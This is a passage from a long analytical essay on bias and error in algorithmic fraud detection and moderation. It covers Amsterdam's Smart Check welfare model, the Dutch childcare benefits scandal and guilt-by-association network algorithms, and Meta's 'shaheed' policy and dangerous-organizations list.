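A common way to set such weights is to divide the number of files of each kind expected if nationality and label were unrelated by the actual number. Suppose 400 of 1,000 Western files and 600 of 1,000 non-Western files are worth investigating. The expected number is 500 in each group, so the 400 Western files get a weight of 500/400, or 1.25, and the 600 non-Western files get a weight of 500/600, or about 0.83. Files not worth investigating get a weight of 0.83 if they are Western and 1.25 if they are non-Western. In the weighted data both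 groups have a base rate of 50%, so the model gains much less from using housing or addresses as a proxy for nationality.

The city needed each person's nationality to calculate the weights, even though the finished model never used it. If the city had deleted the nationality column, it could not have found or corrected the bias.

On the test data, reweighting gave people with Western and non-Western nationalities almost the same false positive share, as the city wanted. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

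Correcting for nationality substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate, as one would expect from the formula above. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and the correction widened that gap too. The city did not know this because it had not checked for bias by whether applicants had children. Men remained as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, since the developers had corrected only for nationality.

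Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about this kind of effect in a letter to officials. He wrote that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. One could test for bias against each of these groups, but the number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined, leaving fewer people in each.

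In 2020, a researcher compared several fairness algorithms at the City of Amsterdam and concluded that they do not always work as promised, according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch statistics office, CBS. The loss of accuracy in exchange for fairness depended mainly on the quality of the original data.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with consequences for the applicants. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. Its flags were about as likely as the caseworkers' to be worth investigating. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch nationals.

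The pilot produced many more wrong flags relative to missed cases than before, and Lighthouse Reports concludes from this that the cut-off was too low. This is expected when a model moves from a population where half the cases are worth investigating to one where few are. If the live applicants had differed from the training cases only in having a base rate of 7%, a score of 0.56 would have meant a real probability of about 9%. The city would have needed a cut-off of roughly 0.93 to flag only people who were more likely than not to be worth investigating. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true rate may differ, but the cut-off was clearly too low, and raising it would have fixed the excess of flags.

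Testing had not exposed the problem, probably because the cases used to calculate the published error rates resembled the training data. About half of those cases were worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applications.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected. It removed a difference between nationalities that existed in the old investigations, and if live applicants did not show that difference, the correction would have pushed the scores of Dutch nationals too high. But overcorrection can't fully explain the reversal, because the bias between men and women also reversed, and the developers had not corrected for gender. Something else may have changed between the old cases and the new ones, such as who was applying or how strictly investigators judged the files.

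The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 of them. A gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes identically. The same 22% difference would be stronger evidence if there were more wrong flags, but 1,600 applications is a small sample for judging several groups at once.

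Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favorable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it obtained the pilot's error counts and published its analysis, although the city ran the calculations itself and could not reproduce all of its earlier results. The two accounts differ less on bias than they seem to. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, which is a weaker claim than saying that it was.

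The sources also give different dates for the pilot. The city had planned to start in March 2023. The Algorithm Register gives April to July with an end date in September, Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The city may have begun with a limited set of applications in the spring and extended the model to all of them in June. That could also explain why the Pulitzer Center story describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving the city without a human comparison. Another Lighthouse Reports page, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, dates the end of the project to the fall of 2024, but the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the city council in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed in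 April 2024.

### Whether more tuning would have helped

De Koning wanted about another year to test and refine the model. The request had some basis, since one of the model's two failures came from a badly chosen cut-off. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The critics thought no amount of tuning would make the idea legitimate. De Zwart agreed that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, but still called the project "fundamentally a bad idea". In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, because the model carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed a model. Amnesty International (2023) likewise called it virtually impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination. De Zwart also questioned whether a government may use past data to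 judge future behaviour that it cannot predict. That objection fits Smart Check only loosely, since the question was whether a form the applicant had already filled in was correct.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found the decision to stop unsatisfying for a different reason. The city went back to caseworkers whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had measured, and many of de Zwart's criticisms also apply to them. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. In October 2023, weeks before the decision to stop, the city's executive had written to the regional audit office that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*,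 2023).

Berkers is right that abandoning the model did nothing for the people whom caseworkers wrongly flag. But this argument supports using a model only if it does better than caseworkers, and in the pilot it did not. The critics' position has the advantage of not depending on the pilot's results. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, accepted that this position applies to caseworkers too, and said that the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. The council and de Zwart wanted less suspicion altogether. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it.

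Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e), takes a position between the two camps. Her TU/e report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), examines how far such quantitative methods match the legal test for discrimination. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university newspaper Cursor, she says that fairness measures can show the size of a difference between groups but not whether there is a good reason for it. Debiasing has a related weakness, since there are countless ways to make two numbers equal, and many are unrelated to the reason for wanting them equal. Weerts thinks a careful agency could use algorithms to detect fraud in some cases, but she doubts it would be worth the expense and suggests preventing fraud instead.

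Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, lists safeguards against bias among caseworkers. A second employee checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. Neither safeguard directly addresses the choice of whom to investigate, where the city had found the bias. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

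## Dutch childcare benefits: suspicion that spreads through connections

In 2014 the Dutch tax authorities stopped the childcare benefits of about 300 families because the families had all used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. The case, which officials called CAF 11, became the best-known part of a scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

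The benefit covers part of the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. The rule is about conduct, since a parent must use and pay for the hours she declares. Parents who want a childminder can get the benefit only through a registered agency, which arranges the contract and handles the payments. The law therefore requires anyone who claims the benefit for a childminder to be associated with an agency as a client.

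### The group investigations

"CAF" stood for *Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators*, a team that the tax authorities set up in 2013 to find "facilitators", intermediaries who help many people cheat. The idea was reasonable, because an agency that invents contracts can produce hundreds of false claims, and investigators who look at one family at a time may never notice the pattern.

But the team assumed that 80% of a suspect agency's clients were guilty and 20% innocent, which it called the 80/20 rule. In CAF 11, officials stopped the payments first and examined the families' papers afterwards. Even if the assumption had been right, about 60 of the 300 families would have lost their benefit despite doing nothing wrong.

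Parents then had to prove that they were entitled to the money. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authorities consistently refused to explain which document was missing or which statement they considered false. If a contract lacked a signature or parents paid their own share late, the authorities could demand immediate payment of large sums, and some families lost their homes.

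This strictness also made the 80% figure hard to disprove, because if an unsigned page counts as misuse, officials who examine a family's papers will usually find misuse. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason not to check too closely whether an accusation was correct.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman called the treatment of 232 of the CAF 11 families disproportionately harsh. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. In 2019 a government advisory committee found "institutional bias" in the handling of CAF 11. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

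### The risk model and nationality

The tax authorities also had a *risk classification model*, introduced in 2013, which scored how likely each application was to contain errors. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores. The model adjusted itself as new results came in, and the officials who used it could not see why an application had scored high.

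Nationality is somewhat relevant to the benefit, because a foreign parent must be living in the country lawfully to qualify. But the office could check a residence permit directly. A parent with a valid permit was as entitled to the benefit as a Dutch parent, yet she still got a higher score because of her nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authorities' use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined them €2.75 million.

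The CAF 11 families came under suspicion because of a decision officials made about an agency, not because of this algorithm. Amnesty International describes the model as a "small but important" part of the affair. The group investigations used an association criterion and the model used a status criterion, so removing nationality from the model would not have helped a Dutch family whose childminder worked through an agency that officials suspected.

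### Compensation in 2026

Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the government had recognized 43,753 of them as harmed, according to the official progress report *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026). Each recognized parent receives at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. About 14,740 of them had failed a quick first test and were recognized only after a full review of their file, in which they could tell their own story.

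The number of recognized victims differs somewhat from the number of falsely accused parents. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 recognized victims were not really victims (summarized in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The dispute concerns parents whose benefit the office had cut for supposedly not answering its letters. The government had recognized some of them because it could not show that it had ever sent the letters.

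In a 2026 letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën), Palmen rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete. The mailing records show only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent replied. Palmen's letter also lists five signs of official bias against a parent. The first is stopping the benefit without an individual assessment. By that definition, a parent can be a victim even if her claim contained errors. Nobody can determine the number of victims without redoing the assessments, which Palmen has ruled out to spare parents more uncertainty.

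Parents whose losses exceed the standard award can claim additional damages. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000 in all. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. To meet that deadline, SGH, the foundation that most parents choose to handle their claim, would need to settle at least 675 claims a month, but it settles about 300, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At its current rate, the 7,250 claims it had in early July would take two years even if no more arrived.

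The cost to the state may still grow. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the district court of The Hague held the state liable for damage suffered by the children of an affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling with Palmen in December in a set of parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### How suspicion travels along links

The CAF team extended its suspicion of an agency to the agency's clients by hand. Engineers have automated this kind of inference and call it *guilt by association*. The data form a network, in which each person, company or claim is a *node* and each connection is a *link*. Investigators mark the nodes they already know to be fraudulent, and an algorithm spreads suspicion from these to the nodes linked to them.

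A standard algorithm for this is *belief propagation*. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (Khalil, Guan and colleagues, 2017) uses it to find malicious websites through their links to known malicious ones. Every node starts with a *prior*, the probability of being bad before the algorithm considers any links. Nodes then repeatedly send their neighbours "messages", which are numbers expressing how likely the receiving neighbour is to be good or bad. At the end, the algorithm multiplies each node's prior by all the messages that node has received.

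Suppose that designers assume linked people are of the same kind 70% of the time. A known fraudster then sends each neighbour a message of 0.7 for "fraudster" and 0.3 for "honest", which multiplies the neighbour's odds of being a fraudster by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. For a person with *k* such links,

odds of fraud = prior odds × (7/3)^*k*

A woman who starts at a 1% chance of fraud has prior odds of 1 to 99. Her probability rises as follows:

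| Links to known fraudsters | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 11.4% |
| 4 | 23.0% |
| 5 | 41.1% |

She has done nothing new between the first row and the last. Her score can even rise because of what happens to other people, for instance when investigators reclassify three of her acquaintances as fraudsters.

Suspicion also spreads to people who have no direct link to a fraudster. Suppose the woman knows a man who knows one fraudster. The system has no other information about him, so it starts him at 50%, and his link to the fraudster raises his probability to 70%. His message to her is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for "fraudster" and 0.42 for "honest", which multiplies her odds by about 1.4. The effect is weaker at two steps than at one, but a person with many such acquaintances can still get a high score.

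### Five links through one agency

Multiplying the odds once for each link is correct only if the links are independent evidence, meaning that among honest people, and likewise among fraudsters, having one link to a fraudster doesn't make a second more likely. A shared agency breaks this condition. If five known fraudsters were clients of an agency and the system links all clients to one another, a mother who signs up there acquires five links to fraudsters at once, and the system counts her one choice as five pieces of evidence.

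One remedy is to give the agency its own node, linked to each client. The five fraudsters then send their messages to the agency. If the agency's probability of being bad starts at 50%, these messages raise it to 98.6%. But the agency has only one link to the mother, and its message multiplies her odds by about 2.27. This puts her at 2.2%, compared with 41% when the clients were linked directly. Fifty more fraudulent clients would hardly change this, because a single link cannot multiply her odds by more than 7/3.

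The two networks represent the same people and facts. An engineer who chooses between them in effect decides whether the mother is treated as a marginal case or a prime suspect, but may see the choice as a technical question about data storage.

Even 2.2% is too high if honest and dishonest parents are equally likely to use the agency. Being a client is then no evidence of dishonesty, and the mother's probability should stay at 1%.

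Networks with loops cause a similar problem. In belief propagation, each message excludes whatever came from its recipient, so a node's own suspicion doesn't return to it directly. In a loop of three friends, however, it can return through the third friend and count as new evidence. Khalil and colleagues note that the algorithm always settles on a final answer in a network without loops but may fail to in one with them, although it often gives reasonably accurate results in practice.

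Two websites on the same public server may have nothing in common, because companies such as Amazon rent these servers to thousands of unrelated customers. Sites on a private server, which one organization keeps for itself, probably have the same owner. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to distinguish public servers from private ones. They link two sites that share a single private server, but require sites on public servers to share several of them across different networks. A childminding agency resembles a public server, because its customers needn't know one another.

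An older scoring method that they also use prevents weak links from adding up. It takes the strongest link to a known bad site at full strength and then adds the others with rapidly shrinking weights:

score = *a*₁ + (1 − *a*₁) × (*a*₂/2 + *a*₃/4 + *a*₄/8 + …)

Here *a*₁ is the strength of the strongest link, on a scale from 0 to 1, *a*₂ is that of the second strongest, and so on. Five weak links of 0.2 each give a score of 0.35, and adding more links of that strength can never raise it above 0.36. A single link of 0.8 gives a score of 0.8. This rule would have suited the benefits office better than simple multiplication, since a parent can easily have dozens of weak links through a school, a street or an agency.

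### What network data adds in practice

Network data can improve fraud detection. Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance*, tested this on a few million claims that one insurer received over six years. They linked each claim to the policyholders, brokers, damage experts and garages involved. They treated known frauds from the first five years as the sources of suspicion and tried to predict which motor claims in the sixth year were fraudulent.

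Suspicion spreads through an algorithm related to Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links. The algorithm weakens suspicion that passes through a party with many claims. It divides suspicion by 10,000 when it passes from one claim to another through a broker with 10,000 claims, but only by two when it passes through a person involved in just those two claims. This precaution is sensible because some brokers in the data handled nearly 20,000 claims.

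The researchers compared models that used different data. The first used details of the claim and the policyholder, such as the amount, the delay in reporting, and the policyholder's age and past claims. The second used the suspicion scores from the network. The third used simpler facts about a claim's neighbourhood: how many parties it involved, how many other claims those parties had, and how many of these were known to be fraudulent or legitimate. A final model could use all of this data.

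| Data used | AUC | Known frauds found in the top-scoring 10% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and policyholder details | 0.662 | 21% |
| Suspicion scores | 0.660 | 28% |
| Neighbourhood facts | 0.719 | 33% |
| All combined | 0.792 | 38% |

The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen fraudulent claim higher than a randomly chosen other claim, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model using only network data did at least as well as one using only the claim's details, and a model using both did clearly better than either. An insurer that checked the highest-scoring tenth of claims would find nearly twice as many known frauds with the combined model as with the model using only claim details.

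Even so, about 93% of the flags in that top tenth would have fallen on claims that were not known frauds. Known frauds made up the other 7%, compared with 1.8% of all claims in the test. A few of the other flagged claims may have been undetected frauds, since the insurer formally investigates fewer than 1% of its claims and the researchers counted uninvestigated claims as not fraudulent.

Some of the improvement also has little to do with guilt by association. One of the strongest neighbourhood features was the number of parties involved in the claim, which describes the claim itself. Links to claims that investigators had cleared raised the predicted risk almost as much as links to fraudulent ones, with coefficients of 0.35 and 0.36 in the neighbourhood model. The researchers warn that overlapping features make such coefficients hard to interpret, but one likely explanation is selective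 labels, since claims near an investigated claim may be more likely to be investigated.

A second test supports this suspicion. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues also trained models to predict which claims the insurer had investigated, whatever the result. The claim's own details did better at this (an AUC of 0.691) than the suspicion scores (0.634) or the neighbourhood facts (0.681). One neighbourhood feature flagged whether any party to the claim was also linked to a known fraud, and the insurer already used this flag to choose claims for investigation. In the neighbourhood models, the flag helped predict which claims the insurer had investigated, but it did not significantly help predict which were fraudulent. The tax authorities based their treatment of the agency's clients on much the same kind of flag.

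Microsoft uses guilt by association on a far larger scale to protect companies against hackers. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a graph whose nodes include files, internet addresses and emails. Unknown nodes start with a score of 0.5. The engineers chose *label propagation*, a simpler method in which each node repeatedly takes on a weighted average of its neighbours' scores, because it ran more than five times faster than belief propagation. They report that 99% of the system's interventions against attacks in progress were correct.

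The links in this system expire. In the published settings, the link between a security alert and an internet address weakens steadily and disappears after 12 hours, because attackers move on and the address may pass to an innocent customer. A link to a particular file keeps its full strength for a week, since a malicious file stays malicious. Suspicion of the Dutch parents had no expiry date, and some were still trying to clear their names years after leaving the agency.

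### When association is good evidence

Organized fraud does cluster among connected people. Campo and Antonio (2024), in *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data*, cite a criminological finding that two-thirds of criminals work with others, whom they must trust and who provide opportunities. They add that fraudsters change their methods once a system can detect those methods, while their relationships last longer. A model that assesses each claim in isolation will miss a ring whose members each file one ordinary-looking claim, and such rings include some of the most damaging fraudsters.

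But the kind of link matters. In the insurance data, Óskarsdóttir and colleagues examined pairs of investigated claims that shared two parties. When both parties were people, 71% of the pairs were two frauds, 12% were one fraud and one legitimate claim, and 16% were two legitimate claims. So if one claim in such a pair was fraudulent, the other was too about 92% of the time. When one of the shared parties was a company, such as a garage, the figure was about 69%. The 92% is rough, because the percentages behind it would fit a sample of only 49 pairs. But the difference makes sense, since two people who are repeatedly involved in the same accidents may be staging them, while many honest drivers use the same garage.

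The clustering also faded quickly with distance. Known frauds made up 0.27% of claims that shared a party with a fraudulent claim, compared with 0.15% of those that shared a party with a legitimate claim. Two links away, the figures were almost identical, at 0.089% and 0.088%. This gives little support to systems that spread suspicion across several links.

Association is thus good evidence when the link records something people did together, such as filing a joint claim or splitting the proceeds, but weak evidence when honest people have the same link for ordinary reasons. Families share addresses and bank accounts, migrants from the same town recommend the same childminder, and some students really do live with relatives, as in the DUO case. The same question arises in war, where an army may treat membership of a group chat as evidence that someone is a fighter.

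A second condition is that the linked people labelled as fraudsters actually committed fraud. In CAF cases, a missing signature could get a parent labelled a fraudster, and a system that spread suspicion from her to her neighbours would have extended the mistake to them.

The tax authorities could easily have tested their theory about the agency by picking 30 of the 300 families at random and examining their papers carefully, while continuing to pay everyone. If 24 of the 30 had made false declarations, the true share among all clients would probably have been between about 60% and 90%, which would have been a good reason to investigate the rest. If only two or three had, the 80/20 rule would have been clearly wrong for this agency. In either case, the office would still have needed evidence about a particular family before stopping that family's payments.

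## Meta's list of dangerous organizations and the word "shaheed"

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a secret list of people and groups it considers dangerous and restricts what users may write about them. Until 2024, its policy was to remove every post that called a listed person "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". A Facebook user could lose a post without any link to the listed person beyond mentioning him, whereas the Dutch parents in the last section had used the agency that brought them under suspicion.

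### How the list works

Meta *designates* a group or person mainly for ties to violence. The Intercept (2023) reported that the list contained thousands of names, including terrorists, drug cartels, rebel armies and musical acts. In the public version of the policy, Meta's *Dangerous organisations and individuals*, the company divides them into two tiers:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in it | Terrorist, hate and criminal organizations; people who carried out mass attacks | Rebels who fight armies without targeting civilians; groups that prepare or advocate violence |
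| Accounts of their own | Banned | Banned |
| Glorification by others | Removed | Removed |
| Support by others | All removed | Only material support removed |
| Unclear references by others | Removed | Not covered |

Glorification means defending or celebrating a group's violence, or wishing to join the group. Material support includes money, goods and recruitment. An unclear reference is one whose purpose the user hasn't made plain, such as an uncaptioned photo of a listed person. Users may report on listed groups, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, but they have to make that intention clear, or Meta removes the post by default.

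Meta usually designates a person or group because of conduct, such as an attack on civilians. The designation then works as a status that still applies when people post about the person or group in connection with other subjects. Meta penalizes a user for her own conduct in writing a sentence, but whether the sentence breaks the rule depends on whom it is about. "He was a brave man who served his people" is harmless if it describes a fire chief, but Meta may remove it if it describes a listed commander.

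### A word treated as praise

Meta used to ban "praise" of listed people. It reasoned that the English word "martyr" usually has positive connotations, so it counted "shaheed" as praise whenever the word referred to someone on the list. The ban also covered translations of the word. The usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply. Meta considered praise a less serious violation than support, but it still gave anyone who used the word this way a "severe strike", and a user with several of these could lose their account.

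Meta had doubts about the rule and began reviewing it in 2020, but could not agree on a replacement. In February 2023 it asked for advice from the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its moderation and whose policy recommendations are not binding. While the Board was deliberating, Meta replaced the ban on praise with bans on glorification and unclear references, but it kept removing "shaheed".

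The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, calls for an end to the blanket ban. People use the word for someone who died serving their country or a cause, or as an unexpected victim of political violence or a natural disaster. In some Muslim communities it is also a first name and a surname. Other languages have borrowed it, so the rule affected many people who don't speak Arabic. Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

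That estimate shows how much the rule mattered, but not how often it led to wrong removals. Meta admitted removing posts that were not meant as praise, but did not publish how many. The word's many meanings are a weaker argument against the rule than they first seem. "Shaheed" can describe someone who died in an earthquake, for example, but the rule applied only to people on Meta's list, and few of them died that way. The Board had a stronger argument about news reports and conventional uses, where a writer adds "shaheed" to a dead man's name much as an English speaker might add "the late". Meta's own consultations had found that the word had in some cases lost its connection with praise.

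The digital-rights group EFF had argued, in a joint comment to the Board, that automatically removing such words was neither necessary nor proportionate. Supporters of the ban saw its end as the loss of a safeguard. JNS's *Antisemitism watchdog slams Meta’s move to end ban on ‘shaheed’* quotes the head of the Combat Antisemitism Movement, who called the word "an honorific term for murderers". CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) warned that the change could spread pro-terror content and urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its remaining rules. CyberWell's worry is reasonable, since a ban on a word is much easier to enforce than a ban on glorification, and some posts by admirers of terrorists will now stay up. But the Board had left the ban on glorification in place.

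### Three signs of violence

The Board proposed that Meta remove a post calling a listed person "shaheed" only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence:

- a picture of a weapon
- a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so
- a reference to a designated event, such as a terrorist attack

Even then, the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation would apply.

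Meta had suggested six signals. The other three were military language, references to arson, looting or other destruction of property, and threats or calls for violence against people. In May 2024, Meta put off a decision on the Board's proposal to test the shorter list first. It gathered posts from countries where the word is common and checked what would stay up under the new guidance. In July, it announced in its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how close the choice was. Meta accepted the proposal, which meant it had agreed to carry out five of the Board's seven recommendations in full and the other two in part, according to the Oversight Board.

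By October 2024 Meta had changed its instructions to reviewers. For a listed man who has died, the old and new rules compare as follows:

| Post | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper reports that "shaheed" so-and-so was buried on Friday | Removed | Allowed |
| A user writes "shaheed" and his name over a photo of him with a rifle | Removed | Removed |
| A newspaper prints the same photo with a report that uses the word | Removed | Allowed, if the reviewer recognizes it as reporting |
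| A user writes that the "shaheed" was right to bomb a market | Removed | Removed as glorification |

The third row is the hardest to automate. Software can look for a rifle in a picture or the name of an attack in a text, but telling a report from a tribute requires understanding the post. Meta raised this difficulty before accepting the recommendation.

Meta's public policy still doesn't mention the word "shaheed," so users can't read the new rule there. Meta expected to add the rule in 2025 but was still finalizing the text, according to the appendix to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, published in March 2026. A user who reads the policy learns that Meta may remove positive but unclear references, and could reasonably conclude that she should avoid the word.

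The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the change as "effectively ending the blanket ban". Among posts with over 50,000 views, the Board's data team found a 19.5% increase in daily posts containing "shaheed", according to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025). The rule change probably contributed to the increase, but the news may have as well. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September 2024 and Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, in October, around the time reviewers got their new instructions. The count also doesn't distinguish news reports from tributes.

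### Why lists are easy to automate, and where they fail

A program can store every listed name with its aliases, convert each post to a standard spelling and look for a match. It could have enforced the old rule on "shaheed" just by finding the word near such a match. Deciding whether someone is defending a massacre takes far more understanding. Lists also matter more to Meta's automated moderation now. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop scanning for less severe violations and aim its automated systems at content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

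But many people share a name. Suppose that 10,000 posts a day contain a common name and 100 of them are about a listed man with that name. A filter that detects the name perfectly will still be wrong about 99% of the posts it flags. Transliteration makes this worse. If each part of a three-part Arabic name has five common spellings in Latin letters, the full name has 125. A filter that accepts all of them will miss fewer posts about the listed man but flag more posts about other people with his name. Other words in the post, such as the name of his organization, can help to distinguish him from them.

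News reporting causes a different problem, because a post can correctly match a listed organization and still be legitimate. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on Facebook that the Taliban's spokesman had announced that schools and colleges for women and girls would reopen in March. The Taliban are in Tier 1. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes what happened next.

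A Facebook user clicked "report post" but never completed the complaint. The click still triggered a classifier, a model trained to detect violations, which sent the post to a human reviewer. The reviewer, who spoke Urdu, decided that it praised the Taliban and removed it the same day. The page and its administrator each received two strikes, and the administrator could not publish anything new for three days. A second Urdu-speaking reviewer rejected the appeal. The post then entered a queue for probable mistakes and stayed there, because Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers for that queue and its software gave other posts a higher priority. Meta restored the post, which about 300 people had seen, on 25 February, 36 days after removing it, and only because the Board had selected the case.

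Both reviewers could read the post, so translation didn't cause the mistake. At the time, Meta's definition of praise included speaking "positively" about a listed group, and its internal guidance gave the example of content that tries to make others think more positively of such a group. A report that the Taliban would let girls go to school does make them look better, but it was also news that readers had good reason to want, particularly as the Taliban then kept older girls out of school. The Board recommended making clear that reporting may include positive statements.

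Errors like this one can also spread, because Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions and a wrong removal can become a wrong training label. A company with few people to correct mistakes in Urdu will correct fewer of them, even though the language has roughly 230 million speakers.

Published averages can hide such differences. At the end of June 2026, about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. This is a false discovery rate of 8–9%. But the average could be 91% if 93% of removals were correct in most languages and only 50% were correct in a language that accounts for a twentieth of removals. The Board asked for results by language or region under this policy, and Meta declined to publish them.

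### Who gets on the list

Meta's list includes everyone on three US government lists, which cover foreign terrorist organizations, "specially designated global terrorists" and drug kingpins. A group that gives up violence can ask Meta to judge its new conduct only after the United States has removed it from these lists. The group may therefore stay on Meta's list after the conduct that put it there has ended. SMEX, a digital-rights organization based in Lebanon, considers the list's link to US politics biased against Muslims and Arabic speakers, and wants Meta to publish the whole list.

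Meta won't even publish how many names it adds and removes each year. It says those numbers would be "data without meaning" unless it also published the full list. This refusal is hard to defend, since a yearly total wouldn't help a terrorist. The US lists are already public, but in March 2026 Meta was still planning to add links to them.

The definitions also favour governments. Meta defines a terrorist organization as a "non-state actor", so in a civil war it can list the rebels but not the army that bombs civilians. Users who share the rebels' announcements without comment then break the ban on support, although those announcements may tell civilians where it is safe to go. In its *Multiple Case Decision* (2025) about posts from Syria, the Oversight Board asked Meta to reduce the "information asymmetries" that its policies may create between the sides in a war.

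Evidence on whom Meta's policy harms is suggestive but incomplete. The Oversight Board's *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities* reports that an independent review, which Meta commissioned after the 2021 fighting in Gaza, found that Meta's policies had harmed Arabic speakers' freedom of expression. The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) summarizes a later analysis by 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, of 3,520 user complaints about the moderation of Palestinian content, including account suspensions and reduced visibility. 7amleh could identify the rule Meta had applied in 1,144 cases, and in 654 of these (57%) it was the dangerous-organizations policy.

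These users chose to complain, so the sample can't show how often Meta is wrong or whether it treats Palestinians worse than others. The 654 cases are also only 19% of all the complaints. Another 2,376 cases may be more important. In those, neither the user's submission nor Meta's message identified the rule the user had supposedly broken, which makes the decision difficult to contest.

### Fake accounts acting together

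Another Meta policy, its ban on *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, is much closer to a pure conduct rule. It prohibits people from using networks of fake accounts to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing, even if their posts are true and their cause is popular. A government, a marketing firm and a group of students would all break the rule by running fifty fake accounts that pose as unconnected voters.

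Investigators look for signs that one team controls many accounts. The accounts may share devices, internet addresses or phone numbers, or someone may have created them on the same afternoon with stolen or computer-generated profile pictures. Posting times can also help. When Meta linked thousands of accounts to China in 2023, it noted that they posted in bursts during the Beijing working day, with breaks for lunch and supper.

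Timing can be strong evidence. Suppose that whenever one account shares a link, an unrelated account has a 1% chance of sharing the same link within a minute. The chance of this happening for at least ten of twenty links is about 1 in 600 trillion. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and even one such match among them would be very unlikely to occur by luck.

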